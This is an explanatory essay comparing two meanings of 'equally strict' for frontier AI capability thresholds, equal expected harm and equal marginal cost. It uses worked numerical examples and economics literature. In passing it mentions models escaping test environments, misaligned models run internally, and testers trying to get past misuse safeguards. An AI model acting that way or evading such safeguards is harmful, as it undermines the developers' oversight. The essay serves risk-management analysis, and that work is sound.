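# Equal expected harm or equal marginal cost: two meanings of equal strictness for AI capability thresholds

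## Capability thresholds and two meanings of equal strictness

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by an AI model's developer, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop work. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, set separate thresholds for each class of harm, or risk domain. Three domains recur: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; and autonomy, which covers models acting without human direction, models automating AI research, and the loss of human control over models.

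Capability thresholds in different domains can be equally strict in two senses. In the first, a model that reaches any one of them brings the same expected harm. In the second, removing the last unit of risk costs the developer the same in every domain. Thresholds that meet one condition can fail the other.

### What happens when a threshold fires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and it must tighten security around the model. At Critical, OpenAI's duties begin during development, and it halts further work until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A threshold's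 safeguard tier is the set of measures it requires. A threshold "fires" when the developer judges that a model has reached it, and that moment is called the trigger.

OpenAI's model Astra triggered the company's Critical threshold for cyber on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released Astra with strengthened protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

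Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives reasons for not using one threshold for dangerous models in general. The routes to harm differ. With CBRN, the worry is that AI lets actors with few resources build weapons that only a handful of well-resourced ones could build before. A cyber attack could hit many critical systems at once. Autonomy has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. The tests and remedies therefore have to differ too. For example, a filter on questions about pathogens does nothing to contain a model that has broken out of its test environment.

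OpenAI requires different safeguards at High in different domains, so the shared label does not show equal strictness. For biology and chemistry, it requires security controls and misuse safeguards. For cyber, it adds safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, when OpenAI runs the model internally on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, its main threshold in the autonomy domain, it requires only security controls.

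### Risk thresholds and expected harm

People care about risk, the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk threshold limits risk directly, while a capability threshold is a stand-in for that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold from American aviation that doesn't refer to what the aircraft can do: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

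Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will hurt. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

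Two recent models show how loose a proxy for risk a capability threshold can be. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers the release of a second model at the Critical level. OpenAI says this model performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at one-tenth of the price per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). The lower price may lead to more attempts at misuse, in which case two models on the same side of the same threshold carry different risks, even with the same protections.

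(The vocabulary is not uniform. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a study of 166 experts, defined a capability threshold by model capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and warned that other people use the term for capabilities alone. Here it means capabilities alone, and safeguards are the response.)

To compare risks across domains one needs a common quantity, and the usual candidate is expected harm: the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, summed over the outcomes, usually for one year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break it down for misuse into three factors:

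expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals with access to a model make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack, 5% succeed, and each success does $40 million of damage. That is ten successes and $400 million of expected harm. Without the model the same criminals would have made 150 attempts with a success rate of 2%, which is three successes and $120 million. The model therefore adds $280 million a year. This difference is its marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline without it. (Marginal risk has nothing to do with marginal cost, which comes up below.)

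Expected harms cannot show that two thresholds are equally strict if they are measured from different baselines. In OpenAI's framework, the baseline for the High threshold in biology and chemistry is the tools available in 2021, while the baseline for the High threshold in self-improvement is OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI specifies no counterfactual for cyber. Some developers use a moving baseline and count only what a model adds to the models already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can produce "risk creep", where many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large one.

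Expected harm also doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare disasters. A 1% chance each year of a $28 billion catastrophe has the same expected harm, $280 million, as the stream of crimes above. Not everyone treats the two alike. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Equal expected harm would require it to be only ten times less likely.

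### The two rules

The equal-harm rule sets the threshold in every domain at the same level of residual expected harm, which is the harm expected with a stated set of safeguards in place. If the cyber threshold is triggered when that harm reaches $280 million a year, the biological threshold should be triggered at $280 million a year too. Applying the rule therefore requires a common scale for deaths and dollars.

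The equal-marginal-cost rule is to set thresholds so that the cost of the last unit of risk removed is the same in every domain. A developer who lowers a threshold applies safeguards earlier, on weaker models. This prevents some harm that would have happened in the meantime, but the developer and its users bear the burden of the safeguards for longer, and that added burden is the cost. If removing a unit of risk costs less in cyber than in biology, then lowering the cyber threshold a little and raising the biological one a little would remove more total harm at the same total cost.

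Koessler and colleagues give a reason for each rule. They argue that risk thresholds can use the same units for cyber and CBRN and can therefore be set at the same level, which supports the equal-harm rule. If done well, they say, this gives a "consistent allocation of safety resources". Later they say that a regulator can allow for higher mitigation costs by setting a less strict threshold. A regulator who does this separately for each domain no longer follows the equal-harm rule. A "consistent" allocation could mean either that the same level of danger remains in each domain or that removing one more unit of danger costs the same in each.

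### Harm before the new safeguards, or after

"Residual expected harm at the trigger" can mean either the harm expected under the developer's existing safeguards, just before the new tier applies, or the expected harm that remains once the new tier is working.

Thresholds that are equally strict under existing safeguards can leave very different amounts of expected harm once each tier's new safeguards apply. Suppose the cyber and biological thresholds are both set at $280 million of expected harm a year under existing safeguards. If the cyber tier then prevents 90% of that harm and the biological tier prevents half, $28 million a year remains in the cyber domain and $140 million, five times as much, in the biological domain.

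Developers use both quantities. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which mark abilities that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards, from "residual risk thresholds", which are used to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy or train further with those safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, made a rough version of the same distinction. It based security measures on a model's "pre-mitigation" score and permission to deploy on its "post-mitigation" score. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains after safeguards, which an internal advisory group assesses after reading reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

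From here on, "residual expected harm at the trigger" means expected harm with existing safeguards, just before the new tier applies. "Harm with the tier in place" means expected harm once it does. The first is better suited to judging where a threshold sits, because moving the threshold changes it directly, whereas harm with the tier in place depends heavily on how good the tier is. Residual expected harm at the trigger is less suited to judging how safe people end up, because a developer could align its thresholds perfectly and then build a weak tier behind one of them.

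In practice, "just before" is hard to observe. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. The company made the formal judgement two weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring had covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August, so part of the stronger protection was already running by the official trigger. The harm that would have occurred under the old safeguards therefore has to be estimated.

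### What counts as cost

The marginal cost of risk reduction is the cost of removing one more unit of expected harm. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and removes $50 million of expected harm, or 20 cents per dollar of harm removed. An upgrade costs another $10 million but removes only $5 million more, so the marginal cost rises to $2 per dollar. The average across both purchases is about 36 cents, which hides the fact that the upgrade costs twice as much as the harm it removes.

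Koessler and colleagues describe the costs of reducing risk as money, time and effort. A fuller list for frontier models has five costs, which fall on different people.

| Type of cost | Burden on the developer | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for testers, security staff and outside reviewers | Higher prices, if the developer passes the cost on |
| Compute | Processors that watch the model instead of training or serving it | Slower or dearer service |
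| Refused legitimate requests | Dissatisfied customers | Work that stops or takes longer |
| Delay | Later revenue, lost ground to rivals | Later access to a useful model |
| Lost benefits | Little, beyond lost sales | Discoveries not made, flaws not repaired |

Astra gives some idea of the size of these costs. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% more compute. OpenAI says it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also warned users that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct link to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. None of these figures is a marginal cost yet. For example, nobody has said how much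 the extra compute reduced expected harm.

A safeguard can cost society less or more than it costs the developer. If a delayed release sends customers to a rival with an equally good product, the developer loses revenue but society loses very little. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own weaknesses. Most of that loss does not appear in OpenAI's accounts. Part of it is a loss of safety, because unrepaired systems are easier to attack. To avoid double counting, an analyst would either subtract that part from the harm the safeguard removes or add it to the cost.

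The equal-marginal-cost rule makes most sense when cost means cost to society. A developer that equalises only its own costs will tend to choose safeguards that shift costs onto others.

### Equally strict and strict enough

A developer can satisfy either rule and still be far too lax. If it sets every threshold to trigger only when expected harm reaches $50 billion a year, it satisfies the equal-harm rule. If, in every domain, it stops adding measures once avoiding another dollar of harm would cost more than one cent, it satisfies the equal-marginal-cost rule but turns down measures that would avert $100 of harm for $2.

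Regulators must therefore also decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the levels used in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths runs from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Regulators commonly set two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the operator must keep reducing it until further cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The upper limit caps risk, while the ALARP requirement depends on cost, so a regulator that uses both draws on both meanings of strictness.

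OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It undertakes to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but leaves open how small a probability is sufficient. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone has analysed a particular risk. There is no settled basis for those criteria. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but reached no consensus on what it should be.

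## The two rules worked through for three risk domains

The equal-marginal-cost rule comes from the economics of pollution, where several factories pollute the same air and a regulator wants to reduce the total by a given amount at the lowest cost. By the equimarginal principle, the total reduction costs least when the last unit of reduction costs the same at every source.

### The principle and its origin

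In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) give the example of a city that has decided to halve the sulphur dioxide in its air. The city could order every factory to halve its own emissions. But suppose removing one more ton costs factory A a tenth of what it costs factory B. If A removes one more ton and B one fewer, the air is just as clean, and the change saves nine-tenths of what B would have spent on that ton. Further shifts save more money, but A gradually uses up its cheap options, and the savings end when removing one more ton costs both factories the same.

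Because a regulator rarely knows these costs, Baumol and Oates favoured a uniform tax on emissions. Each factory cuts emissions until removing the next ton would cost more than paying the tax on it. Since all factories pay the same rate, their marginal costs end up equal without the government calculating them. In one water-quality case they cite, uniform taxes would have cost about half as much as direct controls. They said the idea was not new, though they could find no explicit statement of it. Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972) extended the analysis to tradable licences, and Tietenberg (2003) calls the least-cost result a principal theorem of environmental economics.

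The theorem does not determine the target. Baumol and Oates call their environmental standards "somewhat arbitrary" and prove only that equalizing marginal costs meets them at the lowest total cost. *The least-cost theorems in environmental economics*, a history of the idea, describes it as a third way between ideal efficiency and traditional regulation.

Risk from AI has the same structure if a single unit can measure all of it. Let domain i start with expected harm Hᵢ, and let a developer remove an amount aᵢ of that harm at a cost of Cᵢ(aᵢ). The developer wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the total that remains at or below a cap R:

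minimise C₁(a₁) + C₂(a₂) + C₃(a₃), subject to (H₁ − a₁) + (H₂ − a₂) + (H₃ − a₃) ≤ R

The standard method puts a price λ on each unit of harm above the cap and minimises cost and priced harm together. The combined expression is the Lagrangian:

L = ΣCᵢ(aᵢ) + λ[Σ(Hᵢ − aᵢ) − R]

At the minimum, a small change in any aᵢ makes no difference to L, so the derivative with respect to each aᵢ is zero:

Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = λ in every domain

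The left side is the marginal cost in domain i. The right side, λ, has no subscript because it is the same for all three domains. It is also the amount by which total cost would fall if the cap rose by one unit, which Baumol and Oates call the shadow price of the constraint. A tighter cap means a higher λ. If even the first unit of reduction in some domain costs more than λ, the developer spends nothing there.

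### From spending to thresholds

A threshold is a point on a scale of ability, not a sum of money, so the principle needs one more step before it applies. Suppose a safeguard tier costs k a year and removes a share e of the expected harm H in its domain, and suppose H rises as models improve. If the developer lowers the threshold just enough for the tier to start a month earlier, it pays a twelfth of k and avoids a twelfth of eH. Each unit of avoided harm then costs

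k / (eH)

This ratio falls as H grows, because the same safeguards cost the same and prevent more. Under the equal-marginal-cost rule the developer starts the tier when the ratio has fallen to λ, which puts the trigger at

H = k / (λe)

Under the equal-harm rule, H at the trigger is the same in every domain, so the two rules agree only if k/e is also the same in every domain. Changing λ multiplies all the triggers by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged, so two people who disagree about how much to spend on safety can still agree on those ratios.

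Developers know k roughly, or at least the part that falls on them. The share e is harder to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to do it. The developer first estimates the risk from the model without safeguards. Testers then try to get past the safeguards to measure how much extra time and effort misuse would take. The extra work would make some would-be attackers give up, so the developer recalculates the risk. The fall in risk, divided by the original risk, is e.

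### Three tiers with invented numbers

The tiers in this example are invented, and biological weapons represent the whole CBRN domain. Costs and harms are in millions of dollars a year. With λ = 1, the developer will spend up to a dollar to avoid a dollar of harm.

| Domain | Cost of tier, k | Share removed, e | Trigger when λ = 1 | Harm with the tier in place | Cost per dollar avoided if the trigger is 400 |
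|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 50 | 0.8 | 62.5 | 12.5 | $0.16 |
| Cyber | 400 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 600 | $2.50 |
| Autonomy | 200 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | $1.00 |

With equal marginal costs, the cyber tier starts at 16 times as much harm as the biological tier. With a common trigger of H = 400, the developer pays $2.50 to avoid a dollar of cyber harm when the cyber tier starts, but passes up cheaper protection in biology. Avoiding a dollar of biological harm would cost $1.00 at H = 62.5, falling to about 16 cents just before the trigger.

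The loss depends on how fast harm grows. If harm doubles every year in each domain, a common trigger of 400 starts the biological tier 2.7 years later than the equal-marginal-cost trigger would, which saves $134 million but allows $390 million more harm. It starts the cyber tier 1.3 years earlier, which costs $529 million and avoids $346 million of harm. The autonomy tier doesn't change. Overall, the common trigger costs $395 million more and allows $43 million more harm.

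If a safeguard tier were the only option, the formula would leave people with more danger in the domain where protection works worst, because an expensive or leaky tier gets a higher trigger. But a developer can also withhold the model. Suppose withholding the cyber model costs $2,200 million a year in lost benefits and removes all of the harm. Moving from the cyber tier to withholding then costs an extra $1,800 million and removes a further 60% of the harm, which is worth doing once H reaches 3,000. If attackers learn to evade the safeguards and e drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the tier isn't worth its cost until H reaches 4,000, but withholding is worthwhile from 2,200. A worse safeguard therefore raises the trigger for its own tier and lowers the trigger for withholding the model. This fits the advice in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to set thresholds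 conservatively because almost all safeguards are currently unreliable.

### How much error the comparison can bear

If the harm estimate for biology were 16 times too high relative to the one for cyber, the gap in marginal cost between the two domains would disappear. For example, a developer following the equal-harm rule might have both thresholds trigger at an estimated harm of 400, when the true figures are 100 for biology (four times lower) and 1,600 for cyber (four times higher). Avoiding a dollar of harm would then cost about 63 cents in both biology, 50/(0.8 × 100), and cyber, 400/(0.4 × 1,600). The developer would have equalized marginal cost while trying to equalize harm. Errors of the same size in the opposite directions would widen the gap in marginal cost from a factor of 16 to a factor of 256.

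Errors this large are quite possible. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of current cybercrime damage whose 90% confidence interval spans a factor of ten, even though that damage has already happened. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a margin of safety, which helps reduce the overall level of danger. Using the same margin everywhere doesn't change the comparison between domains, since dividing every trigger by ten leaves the ratio at 16. A developer could instead use a larger margin where its estimates are worse. If it starts from a common trigger of 400 and divides the biological one by 6.4 out of caution, it gets 62.5, the same trigger as under the equal-marginal-cost rule. An outsider who saw only the thresholds couldn't tell which rule the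 developer had followed.

### When spending is gradual

In many cases a developer can buy a little more protection or a little less. Suppose that expected harm starts at 300 in each domain and that spending m a year reduces it to

300 · exp(−m/b)

Every additional b of spending cuts the remaining harm by about 63%, so a large b means protection is expensive. Let b be 10 for biology, 40 for cyber and 20 for autonomy (invented figures again, in millions of dollars a year). The marginal cost of removing harm on this curve is b divided by the remaining harm, so marginal costs are equal when each domain's remaining harm is proportional to its b. With a cap of 70 on total remaining harm, that leaves 10 for biology, 40 for cyber and 20 for autonomy.

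| Domain | Harm left, equal marginal cost | Spending | Harm left, equal harm | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | 34.0 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Cyber | 40 | 80.6 | 23.3 | 102.2 |
| Autonomy | 20 | 54.2 | 23.3 | 51.1 |
| Total | 70 | 168.8 | 70 | 178.8 |

The equal-marginal-cost rule saves $10 million, or just under 6%. Leaving everyone equally exposed therefore adds only a modest amount to the cost, even though b differs by a factor of four between biology and cyber. The difference is larger when measured in harm. If the developer spends $168.8 million but keeps harm equal across the domains, the total remaining harm is about 81 instead of 70, or 15% more.

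The saving grows as the values of b move apart. With b at 2, 60 and 8, equal harm still costs $178.8 million, but equal marginal costs reduce the bill to $135.6 million, a saving of 24%. A looser cap also raises the percentage saved. On these curves, the dollar saving doesn't depend on the cap as long as every domain receives some money. With the original values of b and a cap of 350, the developer therefore saves the same $10 million on a bill of $66 million.

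*A Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) uses this type of curve to divide a hypothetical $1 billion of American counter-terrorism money between two kinds of target. A successful attack does equal damage to either. Without protection, the chance of a successful attack is 2% for the first kind and 5% for the second. The best split gives $340 million to the first kind and $660 million to the second, which lowers the chances to 1.01% and 0.69%. The first kind starts safer but ends up in more danger because each dollar protects it less. The paper also finds that the first kind should get nothing until the second has received $440 million. In the AI example, cyber would get nothing under any cap above 525.

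Splitting the $168.8 million equally across the domains would follow neither rule. It would leave total harm of about 93, more than under either rule, because it spends far too much on biological protection and too little on cyber. *Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocations* models a government that reserves part of its defence budget for equal distribution, and finds that expected losses rise at an increasing rate as the reserved part grows.

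### What the principle needs

The calculations above put all harm in dollars. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, measured in a unit specific to each domain, for cyber and biological risks, but they base their threshold for automated AI research on the rate of AI progress. A rate of progress can't be used as H in the formula, so someone would first have to estimate how much harm a given acceleration causes.

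For the equal-marginal-cost rule to work, marginal costs also have to rise as the developer does more. Suppose that in each of two domains the first $10 million removes $10 million of harm and the next $10 million removes $40 million, because monitoring works well only once most of it is running. A developer who splits $20 million evenly between the domains has equal marginal costs but removes only $20 million of harm, whereas putting it all into one domain would remove $50 million. Health economists have the same problem with rules that fund any treatment below a fixed cost per unit of health. Elbasha and Messonnier show in *Cost-effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation* that such rules aren't optimal when returns to scale vary. According to Epstein, the standard rules assume constant returns, independent treatments and perfect divisibility.

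For AI, independence means that a safeguard in one domain leaves harm in the others unchanged. This condition fails when attackers can switch targets. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender should concentrate money where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site if the threat is an adversary.

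This gives the equal-harm rule some support on efficiency grounds alone, since a defender who keeps reducing the worst vulnerability tends to even out the risk across domains. How much support depends on whether the same attackers choose between domains. A ransomware gang wants money and has little reason to turn to pathogens, but a group intent on mass casualties might consider both pathogens and cyberattacks. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have shown that very large risks can interact even without an adversary when several catastrophes are possible at once.

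### Safeguards that come whole

Many safeguards are all-or-nothing, such as storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on an isolated network. The formula for the trigger still works for these safeguards, because the developer can vary the date on which the whole tier starts. But ability jumps with each new model. If one model brings $300 million of expected cyber harm and its successor brings $2,000 million, neither is exactly at the $1,000 million trigger. The developer should start the tier with the successor, when avoiding a dollar of harm costs 50 cents rather than the dollar it would cost at the trigger. Marginal costs when a tier starts can therefore differ between domains even if the developer follows the rule perfectly.

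A fixed budget causes more trouble, because buying the best-value tiers first can avoid less harm than another choice would. Suppose the developer has $400 million a year for the three invented tiers, and expected harm is $400 million in biology, $1,500 million in cyber and $400 million in autonomy. The biological tier is the best value at 16 cents per dollar of harm avoided, followed by cyber at 67 cents and autonomy at a dollar. A developer who buys in that order takes the biological tier for $50 million, can't afford cyber, and buys autonomy instead. It avoids $520 million of harm and has $150 million left over. The cyber tier alone would have used the whole budget and avoided $600 million.

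Birch and Donaldson argue in *Cost-benefit analysis* that, for this kind of reason, benefit-cost ratios are unsuitable for choosing between indivisible projects under a fixed budget. *Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty* (2003) instead proposes integer programming, which compares whole combinations of projects. Three tiers give only eight combinations, which a developer can check by hand.

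When a tier combines cheap and expensive safeguards, its average cost can understate the cost of the expensive ones. The biological tier costs $50 million and removes 80% of the harm, but perhaps a $10 million filter removes 70% and $40 million of customer checks removes another 10%. When H is $400 million, the tier costs an average of 16 cents per dollar of harm avoided, while the checks alone cost a full dollar. If the developer can separate them, it should start the filter when H reaches about $14 million and the checks when H reaches $400 million. Finer tiers bring the thresholds closer to marginal costs, but the developer then has more thresholds to test for.

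### Safeguards that protect every domain

Securing the weights reduces risk in all three domains at once, because a thief with a copy can strip out its protections and use it for anything. The developer should therefore add up the benefits. If security costs k a year and removes a share eᵢ of the harm in each domain, it is worth buying when

k = λ(e₁H₁ + e₂H₂ + e₃H₃)

Suppose securing model weights costs $300 million a year and removes 20% of the harm in each of the three domains. With λ = 1, the reduction in cyber harm alone doesn't justify the cost until cyber harm reaches $1,500 million. The reduction across all three domains justifies it once their combined harm reaches that figure, for example at $500 million each, so a developer that assesses each domain separately will secure its weights too late.

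The shared cost also has no natural division between domains. OpenAI requires security controls at its High threshold in all three, so whichever threshold is reached first brings them in. If biology is first and its tier bears the full $300 million, that tier costs $350 million, removes 84% of the harm and has a trigger of about 417 instead of 62.5. The cyber tier then gets the same security free. The biological threshold rises almost sevenfold only because of how the shared cost is assigned. The remedy is to take shared measures out of the separate tiers, give them a trigger based on total harm, and compare marginal costs only for the remaining measures.

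Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, similarly separates money for guarding one site from money for border defence or intelligence, which protects every site if it succeeds. Emergency planners call measures that work against every type of event "all-hazards" protection. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that this approach does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond. Safety research may be another shared measure for AI, because accumulated safety knowledge scales down the whole hazard in the economic model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

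Even after this separation, the remaining tiers depend on the shared one. A filter that blocks 80% of biological misuse while the weights are secure blocks no misuse of a stolen copy. The value of e for the filter therefore depends partly on security, and a developer that estimates it by testing only its own online service will overestimate it.

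## Viscusi's case for equal cost per life saved, and the case for equal risk

The equimarginal principle identifies the cheapest way to reduce total harm, but it doesn't establish that the result is fair to the people who bear the remaining harm. In *Risk Equity* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argues that it is fair, because a fair government pays the same to save a life whatever threatens it. He also argues that this policy saves more lives.

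### The target: equal levels of risk

Viscusi complains that governments use "risk equity" to justify inefficient policies, such as capping hypothetical risks to individuals. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up a hazardous waste site, it plans for a future in which people build houses there and children play in the dirt and eat it, according to testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. At 13 sites in one region, the median number of people potentially at risk was 250. A cap on the risk to the most exposed hypothetical child requires the same clean-up whether 250 people live nearby or 250,000.

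Kniesner and Viscusi (2023), in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*, give another example. Orange County, North Carolina, had a nearly full landfill on farmland. To be fair to farmers, the county proposed to put the next one beside the suburbs. The site was next to the county's most affluent development, and the county withdrew the plan after residents showed how much property tax it would lose. Kniesner and Viscusi conclude that anyone pursuing equity should also work out what it costs.

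### The alternative: equal prices for risk

Viscusi wants regulators to equalise the trade-off between money and risk. The underlying model is in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (2006), his later review of the field. A worker can take a safer job for lower pay, and can also spend money on staying healthy. Let π be the worker's chance of survival, u the worker's utility if alive, and v the utility of leaving money to heirs. The worker buys safety, in either way, until the price of a little more survival equals

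VSL = (u − v) / [πu′ + (1 − π)v′]

VSL stands for the value of a statistical life. The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar, where u′ and v′ are the utility that a dollar adds in life and in death. If 10,000 workers each want $1,100 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, their VSL is $11 million, the total they want for one expected death. Kniesner and Viscusi use this figure as the American average, in 2021 dollars.

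The formula does not depend on the source of the danger. A well-informed person therefore puts the same price on risk when choosing a job, a car or a neighbourhood, provided that each comes in many grades of safety. Otherwise the person could spend less on safety where it is expensive and more where it is cheap, and be safer for the same money.

Viscusi applies this to government. If one programme pays far more than another to save a life, moving money from the first to the second would save more people. He finds that American regulation often has an "inordinately high cost per life saved". One reason is that different agencies regulate similar hazards. According to a Cato Institute essay, one agency handles radiation from dental X-ray machines and another handles it from nuclear plants.

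Suppose a million people face a road hazard, a different million face contaminated drinking water, and each hazard kills 50 people a year. Saving a life from the water hazard costs much more. The government moves $50 million a year from water safety to road safety. These figures are invented, and the cost of saving a life from each hazard stays constant over this range of spending.

| Hazard | Deaths a year before | Cost of saving one more life | Change in spending | Deaths a year after |
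|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 50 | $2 million | +$50 million | 25 |
| Drinking water | 50 | $50 million | −$50 million | 51 |

The transfer saves 24 lives a year at no extra cost. It also makes the risks unequal, since people who drink the water now face twice the risk of people who use the roads. Viscusi replies that the earlier arrangement was the unfair one, because the government was paying $50 million for each life saved from bad water while refusing to pay $2 million to save a life on the roads.

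He adds that inefficient and politically driven policies now disadvantage minorities, and that equal prices would help them. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study of more than 1,100 waste sites in which Hamilton and Viscusi found that political factors influenced which sites the government cleaned up. Choosing sites by costs and benefits would have done more for the disadvantaged groups living near them. This evidence covers only one programme and doesn't show that equal prices help minorities in general.

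Viscusi's argument is stronger on lives saved than on fairness. In his model, the same person pays for safety and benefits from it. But when a government moves money from water to roads, some people lose protection and others gain it. The argument needs a further moral premise to show that the losers have no complaint as long as everyone's safety has the same price.

### Whose price

Kniesner and Viscusi turned the proposal into guidance for federal agencies after President Biden ordered them to advance equity. An agency would start with one VSL for everybody. If society wants to favour disadvantaged people, it could add a supplement to their VSL, set at the same level in every agency. An agency that relied on the supplement would also have to report how much efficiency it gave up. For example, a programme that costs $33 million per life saved passes only if each life is valued at three times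 the average VSL, and the agency would have to defend that factor of three.

Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone already redistributes toward low-paid workers. Kniesner and Viscusi report VSL estimates of $5.5 million for workers at the 10th percentile of wages and $34.8 million for those at the 90th, mostly because richer people can pay more for safety. Applying $11 million to everyone doubles the low-paid worker's figure and cuts the high-paid worker's by more than two-thirds.

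Whether this helps the poor depends on who pays for the safety. Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* (2022), imagines a safety standard that adds $9 to the price of a car and saves one life per million cars. With a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $10 per car, so the standard passes a cost-benefit test. But a buyer with a VSL of $5.5 million pays $9 for safety worth $5.50 to them. Hemel still favours equal values for all lives, partly because of the message that unequal values would send. The EPA faced public anger over such a message in 2003, when it valued deaths among people aged 65 and over at a 37% discount. It dropped the idea after headlines such as "What's a Granny Worth?"

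### The claim not to bear too much risk

The opposing view starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes this view in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). In practice, the right usually means a limit on the risk to any individual. A risk above that limit is unacceptable however much other people gain from it.

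Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, makes the case with hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in several industries. In 2006 the American workplace regulator limited workers' exposure to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although its analysis suggested that a limit of 10 would have produced a larger net benefit. The stricter limit lowered a worker's risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At the regulator's VSL of $6.8 million, this reduction was worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The stricter limit cost $112 million in total, probably spread across millions of consumers at less than $100 each.

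In a cost-benefit analysis, the consumers' combined losses outweigh the workers' gains. Waisman instead compares one worker with one consumer, drawing on contractualism, the theory that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. A consumer who refuses to pay $100 so that a worker can have $4,000 worth of protection against cancer has a weak case, and the case is no stronger when many other consumers are in the same position.

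This method doesn't always favour equal risk. In the transfer from water to roads, each road user's risk falls by 25 in a million and each water drinker's rises by 1 in a million, so comparing individuals also supports the transfer. The answer changes if the hazards affect groups of very different sizes. If the road hazard is spread over 100 million people and the contaminated water over only 10,000, the same transfer lowers each road user's risk by a quarter of one in a million and raises each water drinker's by 100 in a million. It still saves 24 lives, but each water drinker's risk rises by 400 times as much as each road user's falls. Waisman would count that against the transfer, although he also gives weight to overall well-being. He and Viscusi therefore disagree most when a heavy risk falls on a few people and the reduction in risk is spread thinly over many.

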